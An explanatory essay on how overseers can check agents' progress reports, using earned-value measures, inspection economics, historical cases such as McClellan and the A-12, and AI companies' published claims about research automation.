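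The projected cost of 150 assumes that the remaining work will go over budget at the same rate as the work done so far. If the remaining six parts cost what was budgeted, the total will be 120. To finish within the original budget, the team would have to do 60 worth of work with the 40 it has left, or $1.50 worth for each dollar. That is more than twice its rate so far, so a team that still promises to finish on budget should be able to explain what will change.

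The schedule index becomes unreliable late in a project. Once the team has finished everything, earned and planned value are both 100 and the index is 1, however late the work was. Walt Lipke, an American software manager, proposed measuring the delay in time instead. The hospital's team is in week 10 and has finished the work planned for week 8, so it is moving at 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 of the planned pace. At that pace, 20 weeks of planned work will take 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 weeks.

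These projections are useful early on only if the indices are reasonably stable. In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise studied US defence contracts and found that the cost index changed little after a contract was 20 per cent complete. Managers turned this into a rule that the final index will be within about 0.1 of its value at that point. If the hospital's index was 0.67 when the team had finished two parts, the final cost under this rule would be between about 130 and 176.

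Later researchers disputed how widely the rule applies. Henderson and Zwikael (2008), in *Does Project Performance Stability Exist?*, found that the index in commercial projects often settled only when the work was more than 80 per cent complete, and that the rule didn't hold for all defence projects. Stability that late isn't much help, and it arises partly because too little work remains to change the index much. If a team with an index of 0.67 does all its remaining work exactly on budget, the index rises to 0.91 when the work was 20 per cent complete, but only to 0.71 when it was 80 per cent complete. The manager should treat 150 as a reason to ask questions now, and recalculate it as more parts are finished.

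### When the agent supplies the measurements

All these calculations depend on how much work the overseer counts as finished. Suppose the hospital's team has finished four parts and says that three others are 90 per cent complete. If the manager accepts those estimates, earned value rises from 40 to 67. The cost index becomes 1.12 and the schedule index 1.34, so a project in trouble appears to be under budget and ahead of schedule.

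Brooks observed that programmers call their code 90 per cent finished for half the time it takes to write, a pattern known as the "ninety percent" syndrome. The claim may seem reasonable to them because they have written most of the code and can't yet see the faults that will appear when the pieces have to work together. A team that says it is 90 per cent complete after 18 weeks is forecasting another 2 weeks. If it still says 90 per cent after 36 weeks, its forecast of the remaining time has doubled to 4 weeks.

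The manager can avoid the problem by giving no credit for a part until it passes a test, and full credit once it does. The parts need to be small, or she will go months without a measure of progress. She also has to check how the team divided the budget. If the team had assigned 15 to each of the four easiest parts and finished those first, earned value would be 60 and the cost index would be 1, exactly on budget, even though six harder parts remained.

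Broad categories hide the same problem. GAO publishes programme offices' figures for how far their software meets current requirements. The highest category short of completion covers 76 to 99 per cent, and it includes the programmes for the Army's new Patriot radar, its Precision Strike Missile and the Navy's Zumwalt destroyer. A programme could stay in that category for years whether it was making steady progress or none at all.

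Agents can also inflate readiness levels. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are competing to build a short-range missile for the US Army, which plans to choose one of them. The Army office in charge assessed the technologies itself and found some less mature than the contractors had reported. Officials told GAO that the contractors may have interpreted the levels less strictly. The dates are also worth questioning, because the office plans to start production in the second quarter of fiscal year 2028 but expects the technologies to mature fully by the fourth.

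An agent can also leave a difficult technology off the list to be rated. Eleven programmes have entered the Pentagon's fast route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme identified its critical technologies seven years after it joined, and several turned out to be immature. GAO's guide recommends that assessors record why they left a technology out, as well as why they included one, to make such omissions visible.

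An impressive reporting system can keep inspectors away. In the late 1950s, the US Navy office building the Polaris submarine missile introduced a planning method called PERT. Planners list every task, the tasks that must come before it, and optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates of its duration. They give the most likely estimate four times the weight of each of the others, so estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks average (4 + 24 + 14) ÷ 6 = 7 weeks. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines the finish date.

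PERT got much of the credit for the success of Polaris, but Harvey Sapolsky found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that the engineers and contractors had made little use of it. Its main value was in convincing Congress and the rest of the Pentagon that the program office had everything under control, so they left the office alone. The office did build the missile, so elaborate planning charts don't prove that an agent is failing. But they aren't evidence of progress either, and an overseer who is impressed by them should still ask to see a test.

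### Which reports to check, and how often

Inspection costs money and takes the team's time, so the manager can't check everything. Townsend, in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), asked which reports are worth checking. Suppose an investor funds a business and only its owner sees the takings. Among the reports the investor won't check, the owner will always choose the one with the smallest payment. All unchecked reports must therefore require the same payment, and the owner can pay less only if he lets the investor check his claim. The result resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the books only when the borrower says he can't repay.

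The hospital could write a similar contract in which the team owes $20,000 if it is late, unless the hospital's own network caused the delay. The manager doesn't need to know why the team was late if it pays, so she sends someone to check the network only if the team blames it.

She may not even have to check every such claim. Suppose a lie is worth g to the team if nobody catches it and costs the team F if somebody does. If she checks with probability p, lying brings an average gain of (1 − p)g and an average loss of pF. The team has no reason to lie as long as

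p ≥ g / (F + g)

If g is 1 and F is 4, she needs to check only 20 per cent of reports. Raising the loss F to 9 would cut that to 10 per cent, but there is a limit to how much a small firm can lose. A harsh penalty is also dangerous if the inspector may mistake an honest error for a lie.

The formula assumes that inspecting a false report always exposes the lie. If the inspector catches only half the lies he examines, the manager has to check 40 per cent of reports instead of 20. If the inspector catches fewer than one in five, checking every report wouldn't be enough.

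She also has to keep checking when she no longer expects to find anything. Suppose an inspection costs $500 and catching a false report saves $5,000. An inspection pays for itself only if more than one report in ten is false, so once the threat of inspection has made the team honest, she will be tempted to stop. As with the secret cancellation date, putting someone else in charge, such as the hospital's auditors, helps.

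### Random or scheduled inspections

If the team knows that the manager inspects on the first Monday of every month, it can neglect the work for three weeks and then tidy up. Surprise visits prevent this, but they can be wasteful. If visits come at random and average one every ten weeks, there is about a 10 per cent chance that another will follow within a week, when there is little new to see, and about a 14 per cent chance that nobody will come for 20 weeks.

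*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies when an overseer should inspect a firm whose quality depends on effort she can't see. If she inspects only to make the firm put in effort, the best policy is random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If she mainly needs to know the firm's quality for her own decisions, regular reviews are better, because she knows most just after an inspection and becomes less certain as time passes. When she cares about both, the best policy may combine regular and random inspections.

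The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) summarises Ball and Knoepfle's result that predictable inspections are best for work that produces breakthroughs, while random ones are usually best for work that prevents breakdowns. The hospital's manager might therefore set a date for seeing whether the team can read the old records, but check without warning that it is making its nightly backups.

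Ahmadzadeh's own model concerns an expert who must work to find the right answer but also prefers a particular answer. His example is a visa officer who may approve or reject applicants out of prejudice without reading their files. The authority should inspect less as its inspections confirm that the officer is doing the job, and should concentrate on the decisions he is biased towards. Similarly, a team that wants to keep its funding is biased towards reporting that everything is on schedule, so its manager would concentrate on checking those reports. The manager has less reason to doubt an admission of delay, unless the team gains from a later date.

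### Checking near a deadline

Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, show that an overseer should sometimes inspect less often as a deadline approaches. In their main example, a chief executive who just wants to make a purchase proposes companies to a board that wants a good one. The board can pay to investigate before it approves a company.

Suppose the hospital gives up on its team and hires a consultant to find a ready-made system. Each month he looks at one system, which has a 20 per cent chance of being good. He earns his fee when the hospital buys a system, good or bad, and he values a fee next month at 90 per cent of one today. If the manager catches him recommending a bad system, she ends the search and he gets nothing.

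The consultant will admit that a system is bad if he can gain enough by continuing to look. The manager therefore has to check a recommendation with probability 1 − v, where v is the share of his fee that the consultant can expect from being honest. The table gives this probability under two rules for the final month, calculated backward from the deadline.

| Months left before the deadline | She will buy any system in the final month | She will never buy a bad system |
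|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 53% |
| 3 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 | 10% | 82% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the client will accept any system at the deadline, the consultant's fee becomes more certain each month. He then has more to lose by getting caught, so she can check less. If she would rather buy nothing than a bad system, his chance of a fee shrinks as the deadline approaches. He then has less to lose, so she has to check more.

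Li and Libgober find that lowering the rate of checks over time is best when checks are cheap and the search can be long. Raising it can be best when time is short and a bad purchase is worse than none. If checks are expensive, the manager should at first turn down some recommendations at random without checking any, and start checking only later. The random rejections discourage false recommendations because each false recommendation might end the search.

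The same reasoning applies to the original software team, although it is building one system rather than choosing among several. A team that expects the hospital to cancel next month loses little if it is caught lying, so its reports need more checking than those of a team with years of work ahead.

### An inspector who can judge the work

All of this assumes that the inspector can recognise what he sees. Li and Libgober give the example of Hewlett-Packard, which bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011 and later wrote off $8.8 billion, blaming accounting improprieties. Shareholders alleged that the board had rushed the investigation, reportedly limiting the financial review to six hours. The board had formally checked the purchase, but a check that short could easily miss a problem in the accounts.

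An inspector needs to be independent of the agent and to understand the work. GAO asks for both in its guide, and also asks assessors to verify that the tested item and the test conditions were good enough to support the rating. In 2018, the US Navy paid two contractors to demonstrate prototypes of a radar jammer. An independent team compared the contractors' own ratings with the results before the Navy decided how to proceed, so the Navy could use the contractors' knowledge without having to take their word for it.

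At the hospital, the head receptionist can tell whether a record belongs to the right patient. She probably can't tell whether the system will fail when 200 people use it at once, or whether a fault will take a day or six months to fix. The manager could hire a specialist to answer those questions, but would then have to judge the specialist. She could have another programmer hide ten faults in a copy of the system and see how many the specialist finds. If he finds five, she has a rough idea of how much he misses and how often he needs to inspect. Similarly, the log of an AI agent's actions is useful only to somebody who can interpret it.

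The overseer may already employ someone with the necessary knowledge. When the US Navy was developing its A-12 attack aircraft, one of its cost analysts recognised the overrun in the contractors' own figures.

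## What informed subordinates can reveal

The Navy's cost analyst was an informed subordinate, meaning someone under the overseer's authority, other than the agent, who knows the work well enough to contradict the agent. The hospital's manager may have one too, perhaps a technician who helps the team connect its software to the network and has seen how much of the software works. He could save her a lot of guessing if he tells her what he has seen and she believes him.

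Four historical cases show how hard that can be. In each, the questions are what the agent claimed, what the overseer could see, who else knew, how their knowledge reached the overseer, and what it changed.

### Lincoln and General McClellan

George McClellan took command of the Union army around Washington in July 1861, after its defeat at Bull Run. In October he told the Secretary of War that the Confederates facing him had at least 150,000 men. Historians put the number at less than half that. Early in December, President Lincoln asked him in writing how soon the army could advance if it didn't wait for more men or better training. McClellan answered that it could move by 15 December if the bridging equipment was ready, and probably by the 25th. He added in his covering letter that he was now considering a different plan. By Christmas the army hadn't moved, and McClellan was in bed with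 typhoid.

On 10 January 1862, Lincoln visited Montgomery Meigs, the quartermaster general, who supplied the army. Meigs later recalled Lincoln saying that the bottom was "out of the tub" and asking what he should do. Meigs advised him to consult other generals. That evening Lincoln questioned Irvin McDowell and William Franklin, who commanded divisions under McClellan. According to McDowell's notes, Lincoln said that if McClellan didn't want to use the army, he would like to borrow it. He sent both men to collect facts from the army's supply departments. McDowell wanted to march on the Confederates at Manassas, while Franklin, like McClellan, preferred a route by water.

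McClellan got out of bed when he heard about these meetings. On 13 January he refused to explain his plan in front of the others. Lincoln asked whether he had at least fixed a date in his own mind, McClellan said he had, and Lincoln closed the meeting. This assurance was even less useful than December's, because an overseer who never hears the date can't tell when it slips.

Two weeks later, Lincoln ordered a general advance for 22 February. McClellan argued for his own plan instead, and his army stayed where it was. On 8 March, twelve of its generals voted eight to four for his plan. Lincoln accepted the result, although all twelve served under McClellan and three of the most senior had voted no. The Confederates were already leaving Manassas. Union soldiers who reached their abandoned lines found logs painted to look like cannon, and camps too small for the army McClellan had described.

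Lincoln did better when he asked about numbers that others could check. In April, General James Wadsworth, who commanded Washington's defences, warned that McClellan had left him only about 20,000 men, many of them untrained. Two other generals checked and agreed. Lincoln then kept McDowell's corps near the capital, although McClellan had expected it to join him. McClellan's defenders reply that he had also counted troops in the Shenandoah Valley, who helped protect Washington.

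McClellan also said he would have only 85,000 men with him, while his own official returns showed 108,000. In his letter of 9 April, Lincoln asked what had happened to the other 23,000 and ended, "you must act." In July he visited the army and put the same questions to each of its five corps commanders. From their answers, he put the army's total strength at 86,500, although about 160,000 men had joined it. After subtracting casualties and other deaths, he told McClellan that 45,000 soldiers must be alive but not with the army.

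Lincoln had no such check on estimates of the enemy's size, which came from Allan Pinkerton, a detective who worked for McClellan. Edwin Fishel, in *The Secret War for the Union* (1996), found that Pinkerton deliberately set his figures high to avoid leaving anyone out.

After the battle of Antietam in September, Lincoln visited the army again and ordered it across the Potomac. McClellan said his army lacked shoes, clothing and horses. Lincoln replied on 13 October that the Confederates were hauling their supplies by wagon about twice as far as McClellan would have to. Meigs's department knew what it had sent, and on 28 October the general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, advised that no shortage had prevented an advance. Lincoln later told his secretary John Hay that he had privately tested whether McClellan would cut off the Confederates' route back to Richmond. McClellan did not, and Lincoln dismissed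 him by an order dated 5 November.

Thomas Rowland, in *George B. McClellan and Civil War History* (1998), and Ethan Rafuse, in *McClellan's War* (2005), argue that critics have judged McClellan too harshly and that he had sound reasons for his cautious strategy. His army was new, attacks on entrenched troops caused heavy casualties, and supplies that left Washington didn't always reach the regiments. Lincoln's informants could tell him that the army was able to move, but not whether it would win. When McClellan's successor, Ambrose Burnside, attacked at Fredericksburg in December, he lost more than 12,000 men.

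### The A-12

In 1988, the US Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract set a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and scheduled the first flight for June 1990. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld managed the programme, and Debbie D'Angelo was its lead cost analyst. A teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants, draws on the Navy's official inquiry to compare D'Angelo's estimates with what Elberfeld reported to his superiors. The table adds a later estimate by Gary Christle, who headed the Pentagon's cost management office.

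| Date | Analyst's estimate of final cost ($ billion) | Navy's report to superiors ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | D'Angelo: 4.6, or 5.0 at worst | 4.1 |
| May 1989 | D'Angelo: about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Summer 1989 | D'Angelo: over 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Spring 1990 | Christle: about 5.8 | Within the ceiling of 4.8 |

D'Angelo's office made her easier to ignore by its practice of putting only the lowest estimate in her official reports, though she also gave Elberfeld higher ones. Her supervisor told the inquiry that this left the manager "maximum flexibility" in presenting his programme. Elberfeld said he expected the contractors' performance to improve.

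Other Pentagon analysts came close to learning what D'Angelo knew. Tom Hafer, who worked for the department's comptroller, visited a McDonnell Douglas plant in August 1989 and found that the company had finished less than half the tools it needed to start production. The programme office let him read its answers to his questions, but not take them away or make notes. D'Angelo showed him cost data under strict orders not to discuss it. When he told her his conclusions, she nodded slightly. He estimated an overrun of at least $500 million, but the comptroller withdrew the warning after others objected. Later, Jo Ann Vines, an analyst collecting data for a review by Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, asked D'Angelo whether there were any estimates besides the official ones. D'Angelo said yes, but Vines didn't ask to see them.

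Secrecy kept the number of informed people small. Aviation Week (1990) reports that the A-12 office omitted a routine oversight report because the software for preparing it was on a mainframe at a site that lacked security clearance. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that General Dynamics had taken government analysts' notes for a security review in January 1990 and lost one set. The company then concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing secret.

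Christle got access to the contractors' monthly cost reports on 26 March 1990. He compared them with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded within a day or two that the A-12 would finish at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, heard this on 4 April. The next day one of Christle's superiors mentioned it to Cheney, but nobody stressed it.

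*The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) reports that when Betti asked the contractors, General Dynamics admitted a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said it could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas expected none. Betti passed their views on to Cheney without his own staff's estimate. He later explained that Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. On 26 April, Cheney told Congress that the programme was going well. On 31 May, the Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors announced that they would be late and would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

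The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate. But Betti should have insisted that the Navy or the contractors show where Christle's data or method was wrong. An overseer can demand this without understanding aircraft. The contractors' answers also gave Betti a clue, because two partners on the same contract disagreed about whether it would run over.

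Abba, who worked for Christle, thought Betti took costs more seriously than any of his predecessors had. Betti had even asked the Navy and the contractors for early signs of trouble, including anything that worried them. But they were the people who most wanted the programme to continue, and they reassured him.

Officers inside the Navy also held back bad news. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), the contractors warned Elberfeld on 4 May that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Rear Admiral John Calvert reportedly told Elberfeld that he wouldn't take a problem to the Navy's head of acquisition "without a solution". Elberfeld then recommended briefing the head of acquisition candidly. Calvert told him to write two pages instead, which were cut to one, and then told him not to bring even that to the meeting, where Elberfeld said nothing.

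Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991. By then, according to GAO, the Navy estimated the final cost at $7.5 billion and the contractors at $5.4 billion. If the Navy was right, even Christle had been too optimistic. Christle received a medal. D'Angelo and Hafer received lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators cited by IMA.

The Pentagon then made low estimates harder to report. In *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost*, Christensen describes a new rule requiring managers to give best, worst and most likely figures and to justify any estimate below the one that the cost index implies. He studied 120 later contracts and found that official estimates had become more realistic, which he took as a sign that the habit of suppressing bad news was fading.

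His data also show that even a pessimistic formula can underestimate the final cost. The formula divides the remaining work by the product of the cost and schedule indices. For the hospital's project in week 10, it gives a final cost of about 173, compared with 150 from the cost index alone. The Navy's inquiry had treated this formula as a possible upper limit, but on the later contracts its estimates at 20 per cent completion were on average 18 per cent below the final cost.

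### Speer and the German physicists

When Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, met Germany's nuclear physicists in June 1942, he couldn't judge their work. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*, he recalls Werner Heisenberg telling him that an atomic bomb was possible in theory but would take at least two years, even with full support. When Speer asked what they needed, the physicists requested several hundred thousand marks and small amounts of scarce metals. He offered one or two million marks, but they couldn't use that much yet. When he asked again that autumn how long a bomb would take, they estimated three or four years. By his account, he then dropped the project at their suggestion.

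Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argues that he held back to keep the bomb from Hitler. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argues that he got the physics wrong and thought a bomb needed far more uranium than it does. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), thinks the Germans reasonably concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. On his account, the physicists had little reason to press for one and could continue their smaller research on reactors.

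The evidence is mixed. When someone at the June meeting asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, Heisenberg reportedly said about the size of a pineapple, which suggests he didn't think it needed tons of uranium. But in August 1945, British microphones recorded him in captivity doubting the news of Hiroshima and suggesting that such a bomb would take about a ton. Within days he had worked out a much better answer. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes evidence that the Germans never considered a bomb that uses fast neutrons, as a working bomb must. The Americans had also missed this for two years, until the British told them, so the oversight isn't evidence of bad faith.

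The date Heisenberg gave Speer was reasonable. The United States needed another three years after June 1942, and by Ord's figures its project employed a thousandth of the population at its peak. Heisenberg could have given that date from any of the motives historians propose, so its accuracy doesn't show which one he had.

Other physicists were at Speer's meeting with Heisenberg, but they belonged to the same small programme. Some of the people best able to contradict Heisenberg had fled. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Birmingham, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was too low, but it convinced the British that a bomb was practical.

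The American programme had a similar problem. Britain sent its findings to the programme's head, Lyman Briggs, who filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Ord recounts how Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He bypassed Briggs and went to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and together they pressed the case in Washington. An overseer whose only contact is the head of a project may need someone like Oliphant, who knows the subject and doesn't depend on the head for his job.

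### Saddam Hussein's weapons scientists

After Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's scientists secretly began working to enrich uranium for a bomb. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes the programme's slow progress partly to weak oversight. Saddam and those around him knew too little physics to judge the work, and the scientists could choose their own methods and hide delays. In the late 1980s Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took charge, pushed harder, and backed a second team that used a different technique.

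A rival team gives the overseer someone who understands the work and gains from exposing the first team's failures, but competition can also lead both teams to promise too much. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel by about April 1991. It had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January, and it is doubtful that it could have met the April date. Fear is a poor way to make such a date accurate, because a scientist who admits that the date is impossible may be punished immediately, while one who agrees to it has several months before anyone finds out.

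Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that lying to superiors had spread through the government. People lied because they feared the regime and sanctions had made real results harder to achieve. Army officers also exaggerated their readiness to fight, which left Saddam with a false picture of his forces before the invasion.

Saddam could question anyone in Iraq, but fear of his power kept people quiet. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) retells a story that Iraqi officials knew well. In the story, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice in 1982, during the war with Iran, and had the health minister killed for suggesting that he step down temporarily. Accounts of the minister's death differ, but an official who believed this version had good reason to keep bad news to himself.

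### Why people who know stay silent

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when nobody will punish them for it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, after experiments in which people passed on good news more readily than bad news, although they had caused neither. H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil divide the decision to speak into steps in *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (2003). A programmer has to see that something is wrong, decide that somebody ought to report it, and feel personally responsible for doing so. He can stop at any step without deciding to deceive anybody.

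The people closest to the work often know the most about false reports. In the survey of software practitioners that Green and Taylor cite (Robert Glass et al., 2008), respondents said that developers at the bottom of the hierarchy were the most aware of the lying and often knew about it when their managers didn't.

News from informed subordinates can be lost at each level between them and the overseer. If it has to pass through four people, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the overseer only 41 per cent of the time. The people in between may also soften the news, as Calvert and Elberfeld did.

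A problem isn't necessarily more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models a group in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but each would rather someone else did it. Suppose several technicians know that the hospital's system doesn't work, and speaking up would harm the speaker half as much as each technician would gain from the manager finding out. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, the chance that nobody speaks is 25 per cent with two technicians and 42 per cent with five, because each is more inclined to leave it to somebody else when there are more of them.

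The manager can avoid this by asking each person directly. A technician who would never have volunteered the information must then either tell her or lie, and most people find lying harder than keeping quiet. She should also ask for something specific. Vines asked whether other estimates existed and was truthfully told that they did, and one more question might have produced the estimates.

### When a second expert helps

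An informed subordinate has interests too. McDowell, for example, had lost command of the army to McClellan after Bull Run. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) shows that such a rivalry can be useful. It extends Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk to an overseer who hears in turn from two experts who both know the truth. Consulting both always helps her if they want to push her decision in opposite directions, but if they want to push it in the same direction, she does no better than by consulting only the less biased one.

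Suppose the hospital's system needs five more months. The team again wants the manager to plan for a month more than that, and the technician wants her to plan for a month less. Her rule is to accept the team's figure unless the technician names one at least two months lower, in which case she will use his. She ignores smaller objections because he would want to make those even when the team is honest.

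| Team says | Technician's best reply | She plans for | Distance from the six months the team wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Agrees | 5 months | 1 month |
| 5.5 months | "3.5 months" | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | "4 months" | 4 months | 2 months |

The team does best by telling the truth. If it exaggerates even slightly, the technician gains by correcting it, and the manager chooses a plan the team likes less than the one she would have chosen after an honest report. If the team is honest, the technician gains nothing by objecting, because the smallest objection the manager would accept moves her plan as far below the one he prefers as the honest plan is above it.

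The rule fails when less than two months of work remain, because the technician may have no figure low enough to name. Krishna and Morgan show that the overseer can sometimes get the whole truth if she also lets the experts respond to each other. Their model assumes that she knows which way each expert leans and that neither is mistaken, so it fits real technicians less well.

If the technician also wanted more time, he would have no reason to correct an exaggeration. Betti had this problem with the A-12. The Navy and its contractors all wanted the aircraft, so he learned little from each additional assurance. The same caution applies to a second opinion from an AI system that shares the first system's biases.

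### When the informant sides with the agent

Even a technician with no stake in the readiness date may acquire one. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) models an overseer who relies on a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's actual circumstances. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it, and the agent may pay him to do so.

Suppose the technician discovers that the old records won't transfer, and the team will lose a $20,000 bonus if he tells the manager. If she pays him $5,000 for reporting the problem, the team can offer him $6,000 to keep quiet, and both will be better off. To prevent this, she has to offer him as much as the team stands to lose, $20,000. She could instead cut the bonus to $4,000, so the team would pay less for his silence, but it would also have less reason to work hard. Either way, she gives something up to keep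 the technician honest, even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

The team seldom pays the technician in cash. It might instead recommend him for a job or be pleasant to work with. He usually values such favours less than what the team gives up to provide them, so the overseer may be able to outbid the team with a small reward. D'Angelo had the opposite incentive. She received a lower rating after complaining repeatedly that her manager was ignoring her estimates.

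### Four conditions

An informed subordinate is most useful when he is competent to judge the work, independent of the agent, able to reach the overseer, and protected if he brings bad news. Few people in the four cases met all these conditions.

| Who knew | Competent? | Independent of the agent? | Reached the overseer? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meigs, on McClellan's supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
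| McDowell and Franklin | Yes | No, they served under McClellan | Yes, because Lincoln asked | Partly, because Lincoln had asked |
| D'Angelo | Yes | No, she worked in the programme | No | No |
| Christle | Yes on costs, but new to the A-12 | Yes | Only in passing | Yes |
| Heisenberg's colleagues | Mostly | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Iraqi scientists | Yes | No | Rarely | No |

A subordinate's competence doesn't have to cover the whole project. Meigs couldn't have said how to beat the Confederates, but he knew how many horses he had sent. Christle wasn't an aircraft engineer, and Betti discounted his warning because Christle was new to the programme. But Christle knew how similar contracts usually turned out, and that was enough to see the overrun. The manager should ask the technician about the network connections he works on, and be more cautious about the technician's opinion of the readiness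 date.

Independence and access to decision-makers can conflict. Until 1989, Christle's office belonged to the Pentagon's comptroller, which kept it independent of the people who wanted new weapons. Abba says this also kept its analysts away from the people who decided about those weapons, who didn't always act on the analysts' findings. When the office moved into the acquisition department, the analysts feared for their independence, but their new superiors started asking for their figures at monthly meetings. The manager can get some independence and some access by having the technician report to her while he keeps working beside the team.

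Overseers also need access early. Abba thought that it was usually too late by the time a problem reached his office, and he regarded his office's successes as failures of management. But Christle's warning came two months before the Navy's $1.2 billion order.

Informants need protection after the overseer hears their news, whether they work for a hospital, a navy or an AI company. If the team controls the technician's next performance review, a promise from the manager won't reassure him much. She can write the review herself and avoid naming him when she confronts the team. If she asks five people the same questions and then demands to see the transfer of old records, the team can't easily tell who prompted her.

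The subordinate also needs protection if he makes an honest mistake. If the overseer punishes every false alarm, he will wait until he is certain, which may be after the readiness date has passed. She can instead ask him how the project is most likely to fail and what test would show whether that is happening. For example, if he suspects that the old records won't transfer, she can choose 100 of them and watch the team try to transfer them.

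## Checking what AI developers say about progress and readiness

A legislator, customer or investor who wants to know how far an AI company's research has got usually has to start from what the company publishes. They usually can't write the contract, set a test or question a technician who works for them, as the hospital's manager can.

It is also hard to guess which way an AI company would slant its reports. Sounding close to a breakthrough can help it attract investors, customers and staff. But it benefits from sounding further away if it wants to avoid regulation or has promised stricter safeguards once its systems pass some threshold. People within one company may also want the public to draw different conclusions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that while OpenAI was describing how AI had sped up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub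 Pachocki, published a separate post about the dangers of that acceleration and called for mandatory safety rules. Readers can't correct for these mixed motives by always adding or subtracting a margin, so they have to check how the company defined and measured each claim.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two dates: September 2026 for an AI system that could help with research as an intern does, and March 2028 for one that could do a researcher's job, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had met the first date and was making strong progress towards the second.

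OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, so a system that finishes one in five such tasks could qualify, as could one that finishes nine in ten. An outsider would also want to know whether OpenAI chose this definition in 2025 or after it had seen what its system could do, since a company that defines its goal late can choose a definition its system already meets.

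OpenAI published several measurements with the announcement.

| OpenAI's figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work | Running time | An agent that runs for 16 hours and produces nothing counts as two days |
| The median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day | Spending, at OpenAI's list prices | What the money buys |
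| Each researcher who runs experiments runs more of them | Activity | OpenAI's computing power grew too |
| Agents succeed at more of the tasks that researchers give them | Results | An AI system judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome |

Running time and spending are inputs, so they resemble what the hospital's team has spent, not its earned value. Success rates come closest to measuring finished work. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but it does show how much the claim depends on that allowance. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures, and says people still choose the research priorities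 and judge which results to pursue.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurements, because they come from its internal records. An outside researcher could make the claim checkable by drawing a random sample of those tasks and publishing the success rate and number of interventions for each task length. Outside checking is even more necessary for the March 2028 date, because OpenAI describes its future researcher only as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Having met one date is some evidence that OpenAI will meet the next, but it set the standard and judged the result itself.

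### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more detailed measure on 17 September 2026. According to Globaia, it divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each kind Claude did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the ratings draw on Slack messages and other work records and use a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and no measured area reached level 5.

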